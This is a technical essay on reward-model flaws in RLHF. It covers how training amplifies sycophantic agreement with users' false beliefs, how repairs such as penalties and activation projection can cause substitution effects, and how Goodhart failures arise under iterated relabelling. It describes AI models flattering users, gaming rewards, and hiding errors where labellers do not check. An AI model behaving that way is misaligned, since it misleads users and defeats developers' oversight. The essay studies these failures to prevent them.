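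Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its other answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, as derived earlier. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by exp(β × λ), so training leaves the odds unchanged when β × λ = log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement even without a penalty, so λ is set to zero.

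When the reward depends only on agreement, the necessary penalty λ equals the reward gap, which is 0.2 points if 55% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer about the shed. Otherwise λ also depends on β. In the earlier case, where agreeing answers score 1, most corrections score 0 and 5% of corrections score 3, the gap in average reward is 0.85. But λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3, where the few excellent corrections already outweigh the agreeing answers.

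Among policies that do not raise agreement, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. It does not change the relative probabilities among answers that agree, or among answers that do not, so within each group the policy keeps what it learned in training about clarity or detail. But the penalty only holds agreement at the base policy's rate, which is 20% in the shed example. Lowering agreement to 5% at β = 10 requires a penalty of 0.36 instead of 0.2.

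Finding a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all false-belief prompts. This λ holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They have not tested the minimal penalty in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

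The penalty needs two detectors, one to recognize false beliefs in prompts and another to recognize endorsement in answers. Endorsement can be hard to distinguish from neutrality when users only imply their beliefs. Suppose the second detector catches 80% of agreeing answers and wrongly flags 10% of corrections, regardless of their scores. In the shed example at β = 10, agreement then rises from 20% to 38% despite the 0.2-point penalty. An infinite penalty would eliminate every flagged answer, so agreement measured with the same detector would be zero, but actual agreement would still be 29% because the agreeing answers that the detector misses keep their full advantage.

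### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a finished reward model without retraining it. The model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from the last layer's activations at the final token. Call that list h. To find the direction for hedging, the researchers record h for answers that open with an expression of doubt and for the same answers stated directly. They subtract the second group's average from the first group's and scale the result to length 1. With p for this direction, they replace h with

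h − α × (p · h) × p

before the model computes the score. The term p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α = 1 removes that component completely. To remove several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular, so that no shared component is subtracted twice.

This method needs only a set of contrasting answers, such as short and long versions of the same correct solution, and it works even if nobody knows the shape of the bias. It reduced the older DeBERTa model's bias toward long solutions and the newer models' bias against them. After the repair for hedging, every model scored the direct version of an answer higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The repair for position made three of the five models less sensitive to the order of the options.

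Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before these repairs and at least 69.3% after any one of them or all of them together. The researchers' formal test for harm allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so the small measured loss is more reassuring than passing the test.

The right strength differs between models. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork Llama 8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1, evidently because removing the whole direction also removed useful information.

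The method did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong guesses without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other losses. They conclude that agreement shares its direction with signals the model needs. This makes sense because a hedge can be identified from an answer's wording, but identifying sycophancy also requires knowing whether the user is right. Removing the reward for all agreement therefore also removes it for agreeing with users who are right.

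### Changing the training pairs

Another approach is to train on counterfactual pairs, which change one feature while controlling the rest, or to rebalance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. *RRM* adds pairs that match an answer written for the prompt against one written for a different prompt, and always labels the misplaced answer as the loser. Features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, then become poor predictors of the winner. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal model and on that labeling rule being right. The rule also does little against sycophancy, since an answer that endorses the user's belief about lightning should still beat an off-topic answer about tax forms.

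The mirrored pairs described earlier do target agreement, but they require someone who knows which answer is correct, and many may be needed. In the earlier case, 3,000 of 5,000 false-belief pairs favour agreement. Adding 1,000 pairs that favour the correction splits the labels evenly, which only makes the reward model indifferent. Raising the share of labels that favour the correction to 90% takes 25,000 added pairs if the wrong labels stay in the data.

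Balancing the data by length can discard useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Bu and colleagues in which this lowered the correlation between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. A method that gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality had the same problem.

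### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether removing one bias can make a policy worse in another way. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four sampled answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran four random seeds at each λ value (0, 4 and 8).

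They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer and state its confidence.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
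| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8, accuracy on open questions was 15 points lower than without the penalty. Stated confidence rose and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones (its AUC fell). Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problems and called the penalty a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

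The model became more overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy contributed 15 points of that increase and higher confidence contributed 4. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer and already scores low with this reward model. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the trained policies declined to answer more often.

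The result comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is very uncertain, and the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. Still, an answer with the average length (170 tokens) or average stated confidence (84%) at λ = 8 would hardly have looked unusual before training, so a monitor that looks for strange answers could easily have missed the problem.

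### Possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the repaired reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any flaw changed other than the one the repair targeted.

| True reward | Other flaws unchanged | Another flaw changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
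| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, using accuracy on open questions as a proxy for the true reward. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the policy improves overall while another flaw changes. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a repair that also reduced a second flaw would fall in the right-hand column too. Developers should therefore report the direction of each change with the label.

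The outcome of a repair can also depend on the data used to design it. A length correction fitted to human judgements may differ from one fitted to a language model's judgements, and the two corrections can belong in different cells of the table.

### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the outcome

Even when a bias involves only answers inside the training distribution, its repair has to be tested on the trained policy's output. Training changes how often different kinds of answers appear, and the repair's effect depends on the other properties of the answers that become more or less common.

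Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.1 points for being correct and 0.2 for being long, and a repair removes exactly the 0.2. Two base policies are each correct 60% of the time, but they differ in which of their answers are long:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 50% | 10% |
| Long and wrong | 10% | 30% |
| Short and correct | 10% | 50% |
| Short and wrong | 30% | 10% |
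| **Correct after training, original reward (β = 10)** | 91% | 59% |
| **Correct after training, repaired reward (β = 10)** | 80% | 80% |

All four kinds of answer are common under both policies, and the repaired reward scores them by correctness without error. Policy A still loses 11 points after the repair, because the length bonus had favoured its correct answers, while policy B gains 21 points. The reward model gets the same score on a test set of fixed answers in both cases.

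Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a proof. On their audit distribution, length, confidence and quality are independent, normally distributed features with a variance of 1. The true reward is quality, the original reward is length + confidence + quality, and the repair removes length. The base policy's answers have the same variances, but the features may be correlated. Training then shifts each feature's average by β times its covariance with the reward, so removing length from the reward has two effects:

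change in average confidence = −β × Cov(length, confidence)

change in average quality = −β × Cov(length, quality)

Four base policies are enough to produce four different outcomes:

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | Unchanged | Rises | Successful repair |
| −½ | −½ | Rises | Rises | Contaminated success |
| −½ | +¼ | Rises | Falls | Harmful substitution |
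| 0 | +½ | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

(The original proof uses +½ in the first column where this table has −½, so the second flaw falls instead of rising. The argument is the same, and the negative sign fits the case where shorter answers sound more confident.)

All four rows have the same audit answers, with the same true rewards and the same scores before and after the repair. Any measure calculated from these, including accuracy, win rate and the correlation between score and length, is therefore the same in every row. Even knowing the true reward of every audit answer would not help tell the rows apart, because they differ only in what the base policy tends to write.

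The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the base policy's answer distribution. If the audit answers come from the base policy and β is known, developers can estimate both trained policies with the same reweighting that predicts amplification. These estimates have the same limits under strong optimization.

Despite the proof, benchmark accuracy is still informative about the average case. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy outcomes was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But accuracy can't show that a particular repair worked.

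Measures based only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair shrinks every score, the policy may show less of the flaw only because it learned less of everything. Developers need to compare the spread of scores before and after the repair and, if it has changed, rescale the scores or adjust β.

### What published repairs have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to certify success. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, and two of those five showed the drop in the survey's own tests. Another 12 reportedly improved trained or selected answers, but their evaluations did not track a stated list of other flaws. Evaluations of the remaining 13 did not measure the true reward on such answers. None of the 30 repairs was evaluated for its effect on confidence in these answers,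 although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of these repairs may work, but the published evidence doesn't rule out substitution.

A correction for length bias can appear to work when checked and still fail in use, as one of the team's tests shows. A method by Huang and colleagues fits a smooth curve to score against length across all prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. The team applied the method to five reward models, which then chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the team pooled all the answers, but it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the second figure is the one that affects its choices. On school maths, the Allen AI model's accuracy fell from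 71.5% to 67.9%.

Activation projection did better in the same test. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models, and a judge that adjusts for length found that the chosen answers improved for four. For the Allen AI model, the answers chosen by the repaired reward won only 46.2% of comparisons with those chosen by the original. The team did not track confidence or sycophancy here either, so the four improvements could be contaminated successes.

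### A procedure for checking a repair

Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations, combined with the measurements described in earlier sections, give the following procedure.

1. Before the repair, list the flaws to track and choose the test prompts. The list should include at least length, stated confidence and agreement. Record the spread of scores under both rewards.

2. Optimize against both rewards from the same base policy, with the same settings. Best-of-N is the cheaper choice and a short reinforcement-learning run is closer to real training. Comparing the repaired policy only with the base policy would mix the effect of the repair with the effect of training.

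3. Measure the listed flaws and correctness on the new answers. Count agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong, and include open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Check correctness with a source independent of the reward model.

4. Repeat the comparison with at least two base policies from different model families. If the repair helps one and harms the other, report both results instead of an average.

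5. Place the result in the table of outcomes, counting a change only if it exceeds the uncertainty of the measurement. Repeated training runs matter more here than extra questions. In the GRPO experiment, 1,000 questions would give an error of about 3 points either way for a single policy, but the interval at λ = 8 was about 11 points either way because the four runs differed so much.

6. If the true reward falls, try weaker versions of the repair, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the penalty. If one of them beats the original reward, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

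Checks for side effects should include agreement with the user, even when the bias being removed is a preference for longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only an association, and sycophancy did not rise significantly in their training runs. But if agreeing takes fewer words than explaining an objection, a length penalty could favour agreement under another reward model or on other prompts.

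For a repair aimed at agreement, the list should also include evasive answers and needless contradiction, because a policy can agree less often about the shed by saying nothing about lightning or by disputing users' correct claims. The result applies only to the flaws on the list, the prompts tested and the optimization strength used, so a later run with a larger β or a new base policy needs another check.

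## Judging whether fresh labels keep the errors small

A repair targets one known bias. Many developers also periodically retrain the whole reward model on labels for the policy's latest answers, which might correct errors that nobody has identified. The case for this practice, the continual-correction argument, is as follows.

A policy can exploit an error only while the reward model keeps making it. In each round, the policy moves a limited distance from answers that people have judged, and people then judge its new answers. If it has begun to pad its answers or invent statistics, labellers see those answers in the new preference pairs and reject them, and the next reward model scores them lower. As an exploit spreads, more of the labelled answers contain it, so the correction becomes stronger. Developers can update the reward model, stop each round early and return to an older policy if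 something goes wrong, whereas the usual pessimism about imperfect proxies assumes a fixed proxy and unlimited optimization. Any error that survives has got past labellers who read the answers exploiting it, so it is probably mild.

The argument depends on labellers rejecting the exploit when they see it.

### Errors that new labels remove

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining under favourable conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. In each of four rounds, this large model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new, much smaller reward model and optimized a policy against it.

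After the first round, the large model's scores for the answers fell below zero when optimization took the policy more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the large model's scores stayed positive at that distance, and the small reward model's scores had moved closer to them. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Training on all the pairs collected so far worked better than training on only the newest ones.

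This experiment is good evidence that fresh labels reduce covariate shift, because the new pairs cover answers that the old reward model had to extrapolate to. The error from random label noise should also shrink as pairs accumulate. But the large model both supplied the labels and graded the results, as in Gao and colleagues' design, so the experiment can't test whether fresh labels reduce errors from a labeller's bias.

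### The same judges bring the same tilt

Suppose instead that the labels come from people who prefer the agreeing answer about the shed 55% of the time. The best-fitting reward keeps this preference, as Shapira and colleagues showed, so new labels from the same people produce the same 0.2-point reward tilt every round.

By the amplification formula, a round at β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. If each round starts from the last policy and measures its KL penalty from there, these factors compound:

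| Round | Agreement, each round starting from the last policy | KL divergence from the last policy (nats) | Agreement, each round starting from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | – | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.12 | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 0.08 | 40% |

A developer who compares each policy only with its predecessor sees three small steps, but together they equal a single run at β = 15. The reward model at each step is up to date and fits its labels perfectly.

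Errors specific to one reward model accumulate more slowly than errors shared by every round's model. If each round's model had its own error of 0.2 points in a random direction, the total after three rounds would typically be 0.35 points (0.2 × √3). If all three errors were in the same direction, the total would be 0.6 points.

Returning to the base policy at the start of each round stops the accumulation (last column). Wolf and colleagues also found this the most robust choice, for a different reason. Policies that continued from the last round could not recover from early overoptimization, and their average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new reward models. But each restart discards what the policy has learned. Restarting also holds agreement at 40% only if β stays the same, and a better reward model gives developers a reason to optimize harder. Aouad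 and colleagues' rule, for instance, allows about 2.3 more nats for ten times as many comparisons. With tilted labels, some of that extra optimization increases agreement.

Labellers' tilt toward agreeing answers may also grow. Training made wrong answers more persuasive in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If it does the same for agreeing answers, labellers might prefer them 55%, then 57%, then 60% of the time. Agreement would then reach 96% after three rounds instead of 83%, and labels on the latest answers would be worse than the old labels.

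### Labels from other sources

Whether different labels would remove the pattern depends on the source of the bias. Suppose labellers give an answer 0.1 points for being correct and 0.3 points for agreeing with the user. On the shed prompt, the agreeing answer then scores 0.2 points more than the correct one.

**Domain experts.** An expert who gives 0.3 points for agreement but 1.5 for correctness would rate the correction 1.2 points higher. One round at β = 5 would then cut agreement from 20% to below 0.1%. Experts can therefore like flattery, as long as they recognize the error and care about it more. When they can't tell which answer is right, they can't reward correctness, and the 0.3 points for agreement decide the label. These numbers are illustrative, and developers would have to measure both rewards on their own experts.

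Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, mentioned earlier, implies that judges who did not write the prompt favour answers that agree with the user less, because fewer of them share the user's belief. They may still choose the agreeing answer because it is kinder.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* provides some indirect evidence. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8% when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3% when much did. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. When more is at stake, crowdworkers may judge more carefully, while users may want more reassurance. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so the contrast may not be due to who judged.

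Findeis and colleagues gave AI annotators search and code tools. For factual answers, their system splits the text into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. On the pairs with planted errors, a simple GPT-4o judge chose the accurate answer 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. Training a reward model on the verdicts made with the tools, rather than those made without them, would raise its reward for accuracy from about 0.5 points to 1.4.

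A longer prompt, which among other things asked the judge to write its own answer first, achieved nearly as much. It raised the same model's accuracy from 63% to 78%, and the tools then added only two points. Tools did not help on every kind of task. A language model also decides whether the search results support a claim, so its errors can still affect the judgment.

When answers are checkable, an answer key or a software test can grade them, and neither is biased toward agreement. If a policy still earns more reward by agreeing with a wrong claim, Shapira and colleagues regard that as a fault in the check, which developers can fix. But people and models write the keys, and wrong keys can reward mistakes the policy already makes.

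Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model on answer keys taken from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy ended up 8–10% lower than after training on correct keys, while the average reward during training was 149% higher. The reward was high because the model only had to repeat errors it already tended to make, much as in an in-distribution exploit. Using random numbers as keys lowered accuracy further, to below that of the untrained model. Earlier work had reported that training on a model's wrong answers did little harm, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong keys were right, and Zhu and Kang removed these.

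All-wrong keys are an extreme case, and making 10% of the keys wrong lowered performance by only about 1.5%. But real keys can contain far more errors than that. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, five recent modifications of the training algorithm did not make up for wrong keys.

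**AI judges.** Shapira and colleagues take their results to support feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which need not inherit human biases. But somebody has to write the rules, and rules that seem harmless can reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, tested this with rubrics, the written criteria that an AI judge applies.

The researchers started from 3,602 values seen in real conversations with AI, such as empathy and supportiveness, and chose 20 because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote rubrics for these values, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that favoured its opposite.

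The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against each rubric for 1,000 steps. Models trained with rubrics that emphasized the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two averaged 2.95 percentage points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, so a short trial run would have missed most of it.

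The effect is small, given that the team picked the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment used one small model, and the team warns against treating 2.95 points as an estimate for deployed systems. The experiment does show how such a bias can enter unnoticed, since a developer who reads "supportiveness" in a list of criteria may not suspect that the full rubric penalizes disagreement. Fresh verdicts from the same judge and rubric would repeat the bias in every round.

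### Which failures of a proxy apply to familiar answers

Some researchers regard errors on familiar answers as a limited problem, because a policy that stays close to its base policy can only do more of what the base policy already did. At worst, the base policy's worst behavior on any prompt becomes the new policy's usual behavior. Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, seems to threaten mainly policies that move further from the base policy.

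*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Variant | How the measure fails | With the shed | Effect of fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It differs from the goal, so selection also favours the difference | A slip lets a poor plan win | Average the slips out |
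| Extremal | Its relation to the goal changes at extremes | The policy writes 5,000-word treatises | Correct the scores, if labellers reject the treatises |
| Causal | It goes along with the goal without causing it | Friendly answers are usually good, so the policy becomes friendlier without becoming more accurate | Help only if labellers reject friendly answers that are wrong |
| Adversarial | Someone games it | The policy learns which facts labellers check and makes its errors elsewhere | Help only if labellers notice |

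*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which supports the limited view. It also calls the regressional kind the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a score for its known unreliability. But a bias towards agreement is closer to the causal kind. Labellers approve of answers that look right. Such answers usually are right, but a policy can make its answers look better without making them more accurate, even when none of them is extreme.

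In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in their experiments, so the two may be indistinguishable on a curve of true reward against KL divergence. They also thought their models were too weak to show adversarial failures, and warned against extrapolating their results to more capable models.

### What the formal guarantees assume

Every mathematical limit on the harm depends on an assumption about how the reward model's errors relate to the true reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. They first suppose that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then give answers that score above a huge number t with probability c/t. This raises its average score by about c, however large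 t is, and its KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. The score can therefore rise without limit while the true reward stays at the base policy's level.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, optimization raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues used a public reward model to score 16,000 answers from a chat model and found that the scores had light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text in 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

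That is some reassurance about bizarre answers, but Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, the whole problem comes from errors on typical answers. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model gives answers within one standard deviation of the average a random error that averages zero, and it scores all others perfectly. Selection for ever higher scores then picks ordinary answers with large positive errors over excellent ones, and the average true reward of the selected answers can't pass 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

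Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, selecting answers that score above a high threshold m gives

average true reward ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps a + c positive. The true reward then keeps rising with the threshold, although its correlation with the score among the selected answers fades to zero. They call this case benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true reward, and there optimization drives the true reward to its minimum.

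The sum a + c is the covariance between the score and the true reward. This covariance is negative on the shed prompt because the inaccurate answer scores higher. The fraction is −5 for that prompt, which matches the earlier example where training raised the score by 0.09 points and lowered the true reward by 0.45. The assumption behind the benign result excludes this prompt.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a guarantee that applies to any base policy on which the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r:

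true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² is a distance measure that penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. With r = 0.8 and a score gain of one standard deviation, the policy is guaranteed to gain at least 0.19 standard deviations of true reward if χ² is 2, but no gain is guaranteed if χ² is 4. In the paper's language model experiment, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a χ² penalty to 16.9.

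This supports staying near the base policy, but the correlation and the guarantee are averages over all prompts. The correlation can be 0.8 overall and still be negative on the 5% of prompts that contain a false belief, so a developer who wants the guarantee to protect mistaken users has to check the correlation on those prompts separately.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a related result in 2024, that a low average error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee a good policy after optimization. Optimization can therefore produce a bad policy even when the reward model is nearly right on typical answers. In the shed example, the reward model is wrong on typical answers from the start.

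### Finding and undoing the damage

Defenders of the limited view can also point out that experts can see the problem. If agreement with false beliefs rises from 20% to 65%, an expert who reads 30 answers to prompts that state false beliefs should find about 20 that agree instead of 6. This works if the developers sample those prompts and the expert knows the right answers.

Developers can often undo the change too. If they find labellers who prefer the correction 55% of the time, three more rounds at β = 5 bring agreement from 83% back to 20%. This gets harder the longer they wait. After six rounds with the original tilt, 99% of answers agree, so only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs give labellers one answer of each kind to compare. Developers who have kept old versions of the policy can avoid this problem by reverting to one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update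 within days.

A rollback does not undo the advice that the old version has already given. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stanford experiments mentioned earlier. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person whom most outside readers had blamed for a quarrel. They read an AI answer that either supported this person's conduct or agreed with the outside readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

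| Difference, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic (7-point scales) | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

These effects hardly varied with participants' personality, demographics or attitudes to AI, so the problem does not seem confined to unusually suggestible users. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to make amends.

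The experiments compared two kinds of advice but had no group that received none, so part of each difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do right after the conversation, not whether they later apologized. The results still show that a single ordinary conversation can change what people intend to do.

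Participants in both experiments also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. These results weaken the last step of the continual-correction argument, that an error readers miss is probably mild. Participants preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and fresh ratings from such users would train the next policy to give more of those answers.

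### Growth with use and difficulty

Even a small rise in the rate of a flaw affects many people when a service is large. If 5% of prompts contain a false belief and a model agrees with it 65% of the time instead of 20%, the model endorses about 2.25 million more false beliefs for every 100 million answers.

Regular use can raise the rate further without any new training. The Meta team tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile that matched the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model when it was placed directly before the question, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so these are not rates for real conversations. Still, an audit that uses only fresh conversations may underestimate sycophancy in an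 assistant that remembers its users.

Hard questions are a more serious problem for the continual-correction argument, because the labels themselves are less reliable on them. Suppose labellers give 0.3 points for agreement on every question, and 1.5 points for correctness on easy questions but only 0.1 on hard ones. Within three rounds of training, each with β = 5, false agreement almost disappears on the easy questions but rises from 20% to 83% on the hard ones. Average approval rises on both. An audit that used only questions that are easy to check would show a large improvement.

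The limited view is therefore most convincing where developers use an independent check, as with school mathematics or well-tested code, and least convincing for long technical work and personal advice, where judges either can't find the error or don't want to. Developers who rely on fresh labels should sort their audit questions by difficulty and have experts spend most of their time on the hardest group.
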